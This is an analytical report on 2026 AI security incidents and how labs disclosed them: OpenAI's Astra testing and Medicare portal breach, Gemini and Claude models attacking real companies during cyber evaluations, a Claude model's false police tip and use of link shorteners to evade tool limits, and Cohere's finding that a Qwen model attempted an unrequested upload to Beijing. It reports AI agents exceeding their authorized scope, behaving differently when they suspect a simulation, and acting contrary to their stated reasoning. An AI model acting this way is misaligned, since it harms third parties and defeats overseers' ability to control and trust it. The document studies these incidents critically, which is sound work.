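In the system card, which includes an earlier summary of AISI's work, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The headline "despite being told not to" fits the second version of the test much better than the first. The September figure is more than twice the card's 12%. The reason is unclear, but the two figures may come from different sets of runs or count different things.

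AISI's main reservation is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But models from other developers had mistaken real systems for simulated ones in earlier incidents, so the suspicion isn't fully reassuring. AISI concluded that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. That is also a statement that a danger cannot be ruled out, but AISI included counts, a comparison with older models and an explanation of what would weaken the conclusion. It was already running experiments on that point when the card appeared.

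The results are more relevant to OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope than to the Critical rating, which concerns what Astra can do. They do not confirm that rating. In OpenAI's own test, modelled on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none, but AISI found that Astra behaved worse than Sol. Which model behaves better evidently depends on the situation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its launch-day summary, included the favourable comparison but not AISI's findings, which appeared only in the much longer system card. On 9 September OpenAI added a note to the card saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

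### A harder test in December

OpenAI did not change the hacking rating in its revisions to the system card up to 29 September. The strongest outside evidence for that rating came on 1 December, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models only the goal of taking control of the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

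This closely resembles OpenAI's second condition, an attack on a hardened target from a general goal. However, because of a configuration error, the models started further inside the network than AISI had intended. No security team was watching, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was disabled for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Repeated attacks on one network are also weak evidence of how often the attack would work on others.

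AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its specialists had no product to sell and still underestimated these models, which is some reason not to dismiss a lab's warning merely because the lab gains from it.

### A warning that doubles as advertising

Two days after the August announcement, Ali (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private* that key test results remained private. A further objection is that outsiders cannot disprove the statement "We cannot rule it out," because it describes the lab's own uncertainty. The lab would have been right to warn if the model later proves dangerous, and careful if it proves harmless. Either way, customers learn that the model is very powerful.

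Some of OpenAI's conduct fits this suspicion. It gave the August news to one outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 100% on ExploitBench among the model's achievements, next to its mathematics score, although the system card warns that the result may be inflated. But OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release and restricted the abilities it was supposedly advertising, which it would not have needed to do if it had wanted only publicity.

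The usual defence of such statements is that waiting for proof would mean speaking too late. On 7 August OpenAI could not know that it would have its answer within a month, and a model can do harm inside a company before release, as the Hugging Face breach had just shown. These are good reasons to act early, but OpenAI could have paused work and isolated its test systems without telling anyone. A public statement is useful because outsiders can then ask whether the lab kept its promises, and governments can ask to test the model. This one was of little use to defenders because OpenAI did not say what kinds of system Astra might threaten.

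So the objection is wrong about the precaution but largely right about the wording. OpenAI was right to speak in August, but it gave readers no way to tell a well-founded worry from a vague one.

### What would have made the statement checkable

OpenAI could have named the tests it had run and given the scores, even if provisional. Benchmark names and total scores would barely help an attacker, and OpenAI published them within weeks anyway.

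OpenAI could also have stated which result would exclude the danger, as the STREAM standard asks labs to do for biological tests. For example, it could have said it would consider Critical excluded if Astra, given a fixed number of hours and no human help, failed to produce a working attack on any of 20 hardened products. Readers would then have seen that Irregular's finding counted against the rating and OpenAI's browser attack counted for it, and the company would have had to explain how it weighed them. If publishing the exact targets would be risky, the lab can give them to a body such as AISI beforehand.

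Finally, OpenAI could have promised an update by a certain date, whether or not it had an answer by then. It did return to the subject on 18 August and 1 September, but nobody outside the company could have known beforehand that it would. A date matters most where evidence comes slowly, as in biology. There the lab could commit to reviewing the rating every six months and reporting what new evidence it had considered and whether the danger had become more or less likely.

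## Medicare and Gemini: breaches disclosed late

OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra on 7 August 2026, within a day of forming them. By 12 August, its security team had recorded that one of the company's agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI told the agency that ran the site 29 days later. The public learned of the break-in two weeks after that, from Australia's prime minister. During those 29 days the agency didn't know about the flaw and left it open, so others could have used it too.

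### The Medicare portal

Services Australia ran a public portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an AI agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

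| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 98 |
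| 6 October | Parliamentary hearing | 110 |

The agent got in between 4 and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, and OpenAI's email arrived about 83 days later, at 2.42am on 10 September, Australian time. The widely reported figure of 84 days, which appears in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent*, mixes two time zones. It counts from 18 June, the date in California when the agent got in, to 10 September in Australia.

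The first 55 days and the next 29 have different causes. OpenAI did not know about the breach until it went back over what Information Age describes as billions of agent runs, so the first delay was a failure of monitoring. The second was a decision. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts". (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, which would make the second delay 30 days.)

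OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and said that it was still investigating. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but Services Australia held the server's logs and could have done part of it. Once its staff started work on the report, they confirmed the flaw within a day or two. According to Albanese, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

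### A breach reported as a vulnerability

The email itself was a good technical notice. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through its public interface, without an account or password. The model had read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found "no evidence" that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

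OpenAI sent this to a mailbox where members of the public can report security flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* commits the company to generally following the recipient's own procedure for such reports, which is normal practice when a researcher has found a flaw but not exploited it. In this case the finder had broken in, and a queue of unverified tips was the wrong place to report an incident. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said it attracted hoaxes. The email sat there for almost 36 hours. OpenAI could have followed its policy and also called the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, which instead heard from Services Australia five days after the email.

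"It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," Albanese said, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His own government was responsible for most of the two-week delay that followed. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office knew. On 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether OpenAI would report the breach publicly. The agency's security chief replied that he would contact the company, and later wrote that he would ask it to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Silence kept the flaw from other attackers until the portal went offline on 15 September, but after that it mainly gave the government time to prepare.

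OpenAI's public statement was vaguer than its email. It referred to "activity involving several Australian government websites and services" and said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Readers could not tell from this that a model had run its own instructions on a government server. TechRadar reported that three other public bodies might be affected, though nobody had confirmed this.

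On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six cases. According to the correspondence Information Age obtained, cases that are ready go public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". That would explain why the Medicare breach was missing from the six cases. The Slow Track follows the usual order of coordinated disclosure, but it sets no deadline for the cases that matter most to outsiders. A fixed deadline for the private warning, and a longer one for the public notice, would have protected Services Australia without exposing it.

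### Gemini and the three companies

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. It did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Irregular, the security firm that later tested Astra, ran the tests. It told Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional organization, but the organization happened to share its name with a real company, and the test system was mistakenly connected to the internet. Gemini found the real company and guessed passwords until one worked. In two later tests, it found other companies' login details in public online repositories and used them.

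Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, about seven weeks before the public found out. By then, 110 to 140 days had passed since the breaches, depending on when in May they happened. Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities.

Google had kept the matter private because there was no damage, and it compared the episode with a bug bounty. The comparison is poor because a company that runs a bounty invites researchers in and tells them what they may touch, and the three companies in this case had invited nobody. Google's better defence is that it told the people who could act. A company can change a leaked password without a public announcement, and Irregular's spokesperson said that the firm had notified "all relevant labs", as quoted in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. Regulators and the public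 were still worse off, because they debated such breaches for most of August and September without knowing about Google's three.

The public also cannot check Google's statement that nothing was damaged, because Google named neither the companies nor the version of Gemini. Google added that the model stopped once it realized it had reached real companies. Anthropic had just had to withdraw a similar claim about why a model acted as it did.

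Some coverage made the incidents sound stranger than they were. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributed the breaches to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner, which is hard to reconcile with the word "escaped" in its title. The Hindustan Times headline *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* described the victims as AI companies, although Google had not identified them.

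### Anthropic's search of its past tests

Without being asked, Anthropic began reviewing its old hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach, and stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the following day the company had examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic notified Irregular, which had built the tests, and contacted the victims on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed the break-ins, and was still trying to reach the third.

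The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access, but there was.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website name matched that of its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
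- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic took three days from discovery to private notice and six to publication, far less time than OpenAI took with Medicare, but the speed made its disclosure somewhat less accurate. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the July search had missed because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the transcripts while gathering material for METR. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its own target and tried eight times to quit the exercise. Unable to leave, it attacked a stranger's machine and saw one person's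 private information.

The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) flagged. It found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also took back part of its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September it had tested this by resampling, which means restarting the model from a point in the original transcript, sometimes with the evidence altered, to see whether it acts differently. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence that its target was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence left no doubt. The research model, whose decision to stop had given Anthropic "cautious optimism", kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims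 about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

It blamed its wish to disclose quickly, which is partly fair, and the July post had warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases. Still, the corrections all went in the same direction. The September summary also includes Opus 4.7's deletion of records at the company it attacked, which the July account left out. Logs of what a model did are available from the first day, though someone still has to read them carefully. A first report can leave open why the model did it, since finding out takes weeks of experiments.

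METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It has broader access than the outside investigators had at OpenAI, because Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

### The October report and the false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes smaller incidents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic judged the cases to have had "minimal real-world impact". It named none of the organizations, partly at their request, and said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

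One of them, the Philadelphia police department, identified itself. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched a description, though the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police had marked the message as spam and never passed it on. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

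Most of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police in the week of 5 October, seven to 11 days later. That was slower than in July, though no one needed to patch anything.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that, according to the State Department, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The White House described the incidents in the same batch of disclosures as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", which is much harsher than "minimal real-world impact". "Fraudulent" implies intent to deceive, but Anthropic interpreted the police transcript as Claude making up example content, and this time it said that its view might change with further analysis.

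| Case | Lab learned of it | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the government |
| Google, three companies | Late July | Date unclear | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | 24 July | 27 July, one not yet reached | 30 July |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 28 September | Week of 5 October | 9 October |

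### Sharing the blame with Irregular

Irregular built all four tests in which Claude attacked real organizations, and it also ran Google's. Moon reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular also caused an incident that Meta had disclosed. A testing firm with several large customers can repeat one mistake across the industry, and no single customer can see the pattern.

In July Anthropic described the cause as "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It listed checks either side could have made, such as testing the internet connection beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. It also admitted that it had not stated in its prompt which systems were in scope, and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular said it had resolved "all known issues on our end".

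Anthropic's version is more convincing because a lab that switches off a model's safeguards can check for itself whether the test machine is online. Misconfiguration also does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test where AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

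The labs have legal reasons to care how readers divide the blame. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a criminal complaint from a victim could oblige prosecutors to investigate. He also said that vendors who use such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire". Australia's taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach involved an offence.

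### Attribution from outside the lab

A website's owner or an outside researcher may spot an AI agent's activity before any lab has admitted to it, but usually cannot prove who was running the agent. In September, Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI systems behave, published reports on such activity, including a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* describes the agents as presumably linked to OpenAI.

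"Presumably" conveys the right degree of confidence. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents interacted in unintended ways with the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, so the link was plausible, but confirming it would require OpenAI's own records. The word applies only to who owned the agents, while the attempted attack and its failure are stated as facts. "Crude" and "unsuccessful" also matter, because a headline about AI agents attacking a federal department would suggest something much worse.

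### What the law required

State laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) require AI developers to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how companies that sign it, including OpenAI, can meet that requirement.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
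|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, two to 15 for other harms, from learning that the model was involved |
| Who is told | California's Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger a suitable authority such as the police | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
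| What may be preliminary | A short, plain statement, which the developer can amend | A short, plain statement | A first report with approximate dates, then updates and a final report |
| In force on 18 June 2026 | Yes, since 1 January | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, but the EU could not impose penalties until 2 August |
| Deadline if counted from 12 August | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August |
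| Would Medicare qualify? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Doubtful |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all three deadlines, but it probably broke none of these rules, because their triggers are so narrow. SB 53 covers a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
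2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

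Nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach. The agent got past the Australian government's restrictions, not OpenAI's, so the fourth trigger doesn't fit either. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to use much the same list. The version the state legislature first passed would have come closer to covering the breach, since it included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But it counted such behavior only where it was evidence of an increased risk of very large harm.

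The EU code fits best because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. But the agent read program files and aggregate statistics, and the agency rated the impact as low. It is also unclear whether the duty covers an internal model that broke into a server in Australia, because the AI Act mainly governs models offered in Europe.

More seriously, none of the three requires the developer to tell the organization whose system its model entered. If the Medicare breach had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it to an emergency office in California. That report would have been exempt from public records requests, and Services Australia could have kept running the flawed portal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on handling "critical safety incidents" and reporting them externally. A lab that builds its procedures around that term still needs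 a separate rule for notifying victims.

The US government moved towards a duty to notify affected parties on the day of Anthropic's October report. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* adds that officials were now requiring AI companies to tell those parties about security incidents involving their models. The state laws and the EU code do not require this. The new duty would have helped Services Australia only if it applied to victims abroad and set a deadline short enough to make a difference.

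## Cohere's report on Alibaba's Qwen model

The Canadian AI company Cohere made a security finding about a competitor's model, Alibaba's Qwen, and published it three days later, on 26 October 2026. Cohere had a reason to play up the finding, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reasons to play down the breaches described above, which involved their own models. Cohere also had no access to the training records that might have explained what it saw.

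Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that one of Alibaba's Qwen models tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is a preview of Alibaba's next design, and its weights have been available for anyone to download since August. Many organizations run open-weight models on their own servers because they expect their data to stay there, but Cohere argues that hosting a model yourself does not make it trustworthy.

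### The blocked upload

Cohere was running CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents do the work of a security analyst. It asked the model to write a rule that detects malicious file downloads. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, describes what the model did instead:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer tools the machine had.
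3. It read the machine's network settings.
4. It tried to upload a short test string to a bucket (a container for stored files) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing.
5. It checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection. When Cohere reran the prompt, the model wrote a correct rule.

Cohere wrote that on a computer with normal network access, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". But the upload would have succeeded only if the bucket existed and accepted uploads from strangers. The string was only placeholder text, so even a successful upload would have revealed very little.

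Cohere offered two explanations for the behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). It could be a harmless remnant of Alibaba's training environments or a deliberate mechanism to "call home". Cohere said nobody outside the lab that trained the model could tell which was right.

Outside researchers thought an accident was more likely than a deliberate mechanism. The Indian Express explains that Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments. If these routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do it by default. Alibaba's public documentation makes this a little more plausible. The sample code in Alibaba Cloud's *Upload local files to get temporary URLs* uses the Beijing region unless the programmer changes it, so a model that had learned from similar code might write a Beijing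 address without anyone planning it. The placeholder text also fits an accident, though a deliberate mechanism might begin by testing the connection too.

### From one in 100,000 to 100 a week

Cohere reported that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. It estimated that, at that rate, a service handling 10 million actions a week might see as many as 100 attempts a week.

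The division is correct, but 100 is not a firm upper limit. If Cohere saw one attempt in 200,000 calls, the best estimate for the service would be 50 attempts a week, but the 95% range by Wilson's method would run from about 9 to 280. "As many as" has the same weakness as "at most" in OpenAI's GPT-4 study. Readers need the number of attempts and the total number of calls, but *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, a Reuters story published by CNA, gives neither.

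The estimate also assumes that the service gives the model the same kind of work as Cohere did. An agent that cannot run network commands could not make the attempt. And 100 attempts would not necessarily mean 100 leaks, since a company that blocks unapproved connections would stop them, as Cohere's test environment did.

Retelling can change even the unit of a rate. Radar Digital's *Cohere reports Alibaba's Qwen AI attempted to send data* (2026) gave the rate as fewer than one in 100,000 evaluations, rather than calls. If an evaluation takes 50 calls, one in 100,000 calls is one in 2,000 evaluations, so this version would make the behaviour look 50 times rarer.

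### Rates from prefilled commands

To find out what had triggered the upload, Cohere used a technique called prefilling. It gave the model the start of a network command and let the model finish it, hundreds of times. Constantin reports results that look very different from the spontaneous rate:

| What Cohere gave the model | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary task | Behaviour like the attempted upload | Fewer than 1 call in 100,000 |
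| The start of a network command | Use of the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys | 23% to 36% of completions |
| The start of a command, without and then with an option that saves a download | Any web address | 4%, then 92% |
| The same | Addresses on Cohere's watchlist | 0.5%, then 23% |

The first row measures how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work, while the others measure what it writes after someone has prefilled part of a command that it might rarely start by itself. To estimate how often the model would write the same thing in ordinary work, you would have to multiply the prefilled rate by the chance that it starts such a command unprompted.

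Suppose it does so once in 50,000 calls, then chooses an address on the watchlist in 23% of those calls. The combined rate is about one in 217,000, or 46 cases in 10 million calls. Reporting 23% as the model's overall frequency would imply 2.3 million. The rows also count different things, because a model can write a suspicious address without uploading anything to it.

The jump from 4% to 92% is less alarming than it looks, because a command that saves a download needs an address to download from, and the added option mostly prompted the model to supply one. If the percentages in the last two rows are shares of the same completions, the share of web addresses on the watchlist doubled, from about one in eight before the change to one in four after it. That is a much smaller increase than the 46-fold rise from 0.5% to 23%.

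Prefilling is still a reasonable way to study a rare behaviour, and it resembles the resampling Anthropic used on its own incidents. It can show which addresses a model tends to produce, but readers would need results from other models given the same commands to tell whether Qwen is unusual. Cohere interpreted the requests for access keys as an attempt to steal credentials, but ordinary cloud software uses the same address. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) notes that Cohere conceded that the habit does not prove intent.

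### The criticisms and Cohere's replies

Critics said that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt happened without prefilling. This is a good answer to the suggestion that Cohere had caused the upload attempt, but the prefilled percentages still don't show how often the behaviour occurs without prefilling.

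Other researchers objected to the suggestion of espionage. Ivan Zhang, one of Cohere's founders, told TechCrunch, "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation." He added that Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training. Figures for those models would have helped readers judge the figures for Qwen.

林 (2026) reports in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮* that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, was most troubled that the model's reasoning had given no warning, so monitoring it would not have prevented the attempt. His point about monitoring is fair, but the lack of warning is weak evidence of concealment, because a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what it does next, as Anthropic had found with Claude.

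Cohere has a clear commercial interest, since it sells models to governments as "sovereign AI" and promotes them in its post. According to Bot Mutiny, the test came from Cohere Cyber, a new business tied to Cohere's planned purchase of Aisle, the company that had reproduced many of Anthropic's Mythos examples. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* reports that Cohere has released an open model of its own, so it has no general objection to open models and competes directly with Qwen.

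The post also called on governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. A week earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Zhang said, "I'm not asking for full regulation of these open weights models," and added that companies should treat them like any other downloaded program. But Cohere would benefit from a much narrower rule that kept Chinese models out of government.

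### What the raw traces changed

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces (step-by-step records of its tests) on Hugging Face, with a script for reproducing the behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that one initial sceptic examined the traces and found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses. The sceptic found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor (a hidden means of access) or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

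One reviewer accepted that the model produces such addresses but rejected the suggestion of a plot, two claims that the first reports had combined. This was one person's judgment, not a replication. Cohere had no victims to protect and no attackers to alert, so it could have released the traces with the original post.

Outsiders can also run the model themselves. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) described trying compressed versions on a small desktop machine. But reproducing the spontaneous behaviour is much harder. If it occurs once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who made 10,000 calls would see nothing about 90% of the time, so failing to see it in that many calls would be almost uninformative. Measuring the prefilled rates takes only a few hundred completions, so outsiders will probably confirm those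 first, and could easily think they had confirmed the spontaneous rate too.

Publishing traces carries a small risk of drawing attention to something that can be exploited. If the model invents the name of a storage bucket that nobody owns, a reader could register the name and wait for files to arrive. A lab should check the traces for such names and mask them before publication.

### Caveats and headlines

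Cohere used the phrase "concerning behavior" in its title and did not name Alibaba or China there. Reuters wrote in its headline that the model "secretly" tried to reach Beijing, and IBTimes UK added "Shock Test". "Secretly" implies an intention to hide, which Cohere said it could not establish. But both headlines identified Cohere as a rival, and The Next Web put the low rate and the two explanations directly under its headline.

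Cohere's staff were not always careful either. The Next Web quoted co-founder Nick Frosst as saying Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", although the reported test covered only one model. The post's opening summary also mentions Beijing and the contradictory reasoning but not how rare the behaviour was. A fair headline would have been "Qwen model made a rare, blocked attempt to contact a Beijing server, cause unknown".

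The Indian Express reported that outside researchers were quick to dismiss the threat to data privacy. Their dismissal overcorrects, because an accidental upload can expose a company's files just as a deliberate one can. The same precautions apply to both. According to 林, advice from Cohere and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, includes restricting an agent's permissions and letting it connect only to approved destinations.

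### Duties towards a rival

It is unclear whether Cohere told Alibaba before publishing. Reuters reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours, and Bot Mutiny noted that neither Cohere's post nor TechCrunch's report included a response from Alibaba. The missing response does not show that Alibaba refused to answer.

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the vendor about a flaw before making it public. On the same Monday, the security firm Xint published details of a flaw that had let it extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, Xint discovered the flaw in August, and OpenAI fixed it on 23 October, three days before publication.

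Cohere had less reason to wait for months, because Alibaba cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, while users can block outgoing connections as soon as they hear of the problem. But a few days' notice would have done little harm, and Alibaba could have found out who owned the bucket and whether its training environments used it. Those facts would have helped decide between the two explanations. If Alibaba had not replied, Cohere could have told readers when it asked.

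A lab that suspects a deliberate mechanism may worry that notifying the developer would warn the culprit. Alibaba could not have destroyed the main evidence, since the weights were public and Cohere held the traces. It might still have deleted the bucket, so Cohere could first have given its evidence to a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC before contacting Alibaba.

The lab should also run the same test on its own models and publish the results side by side. It should state its commercial interest next to the claim and keep sales material and requests to governments out of the technical report.

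Outside review matters even more when nobody else can repeat the test. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic wrote to two US senators in June 2026, accusing Alibaba's Qwen team of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude and copy its abilities. Anyone can download Qwen and look for the behaviour Cohere described, but checking Anthropic's accusation would require access to Anthropic's account records.

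## Whether hype draws attention away from other risks

Critics accused Cohere, like OpenAI and Anthropic before it, of making a finding sound worse than it was. Some critics of AI warnings also argue that alarming announcements draw attention away from more important risks. This argument combines at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim about alarming findings | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
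|---|---|---|
| They crowd out public concern for present harms | People who read them worry less about harms such as bias or fraud | Concern about those harms stays level or rises |
| They pull defenders' time and money from basic security | Organizations move staff or money away from patching and login protection | Spending on the basics holds steady or grows |
| They steer lawmakers to the wrong problems | Lawmakers drop work on a documented harm to deal with an exaggerated one | The new rules address a real gap, and other work continues |
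| They make later warnings less believable | People who saw one warning fail respond less to a later, accurate one | People judge each warning on its evidence |

The first three claims assume that attention to one risk takes attention away from others. But if a security team gets extra money after a frightening headline and spends its old budget as before, its other work doesn't suffer. Even if the team does neglect other work, the complaint holds only if that work was more valuable than the work that replaced it.

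People who say hype draws attention away from other risks are usually talking about predictions of human extinction, not security findings. *Nature*'s editors urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial and disputes it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contrasts "speculative" talk of extinction with job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power.

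The argument does not fully apply to hacking, which already causes harm. Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from immediate issues, and it included cyberattacks in its list of near-term security risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. A report of a real break-in therefore concerns one of the problems these critics want governments to address.

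### Criti-hype

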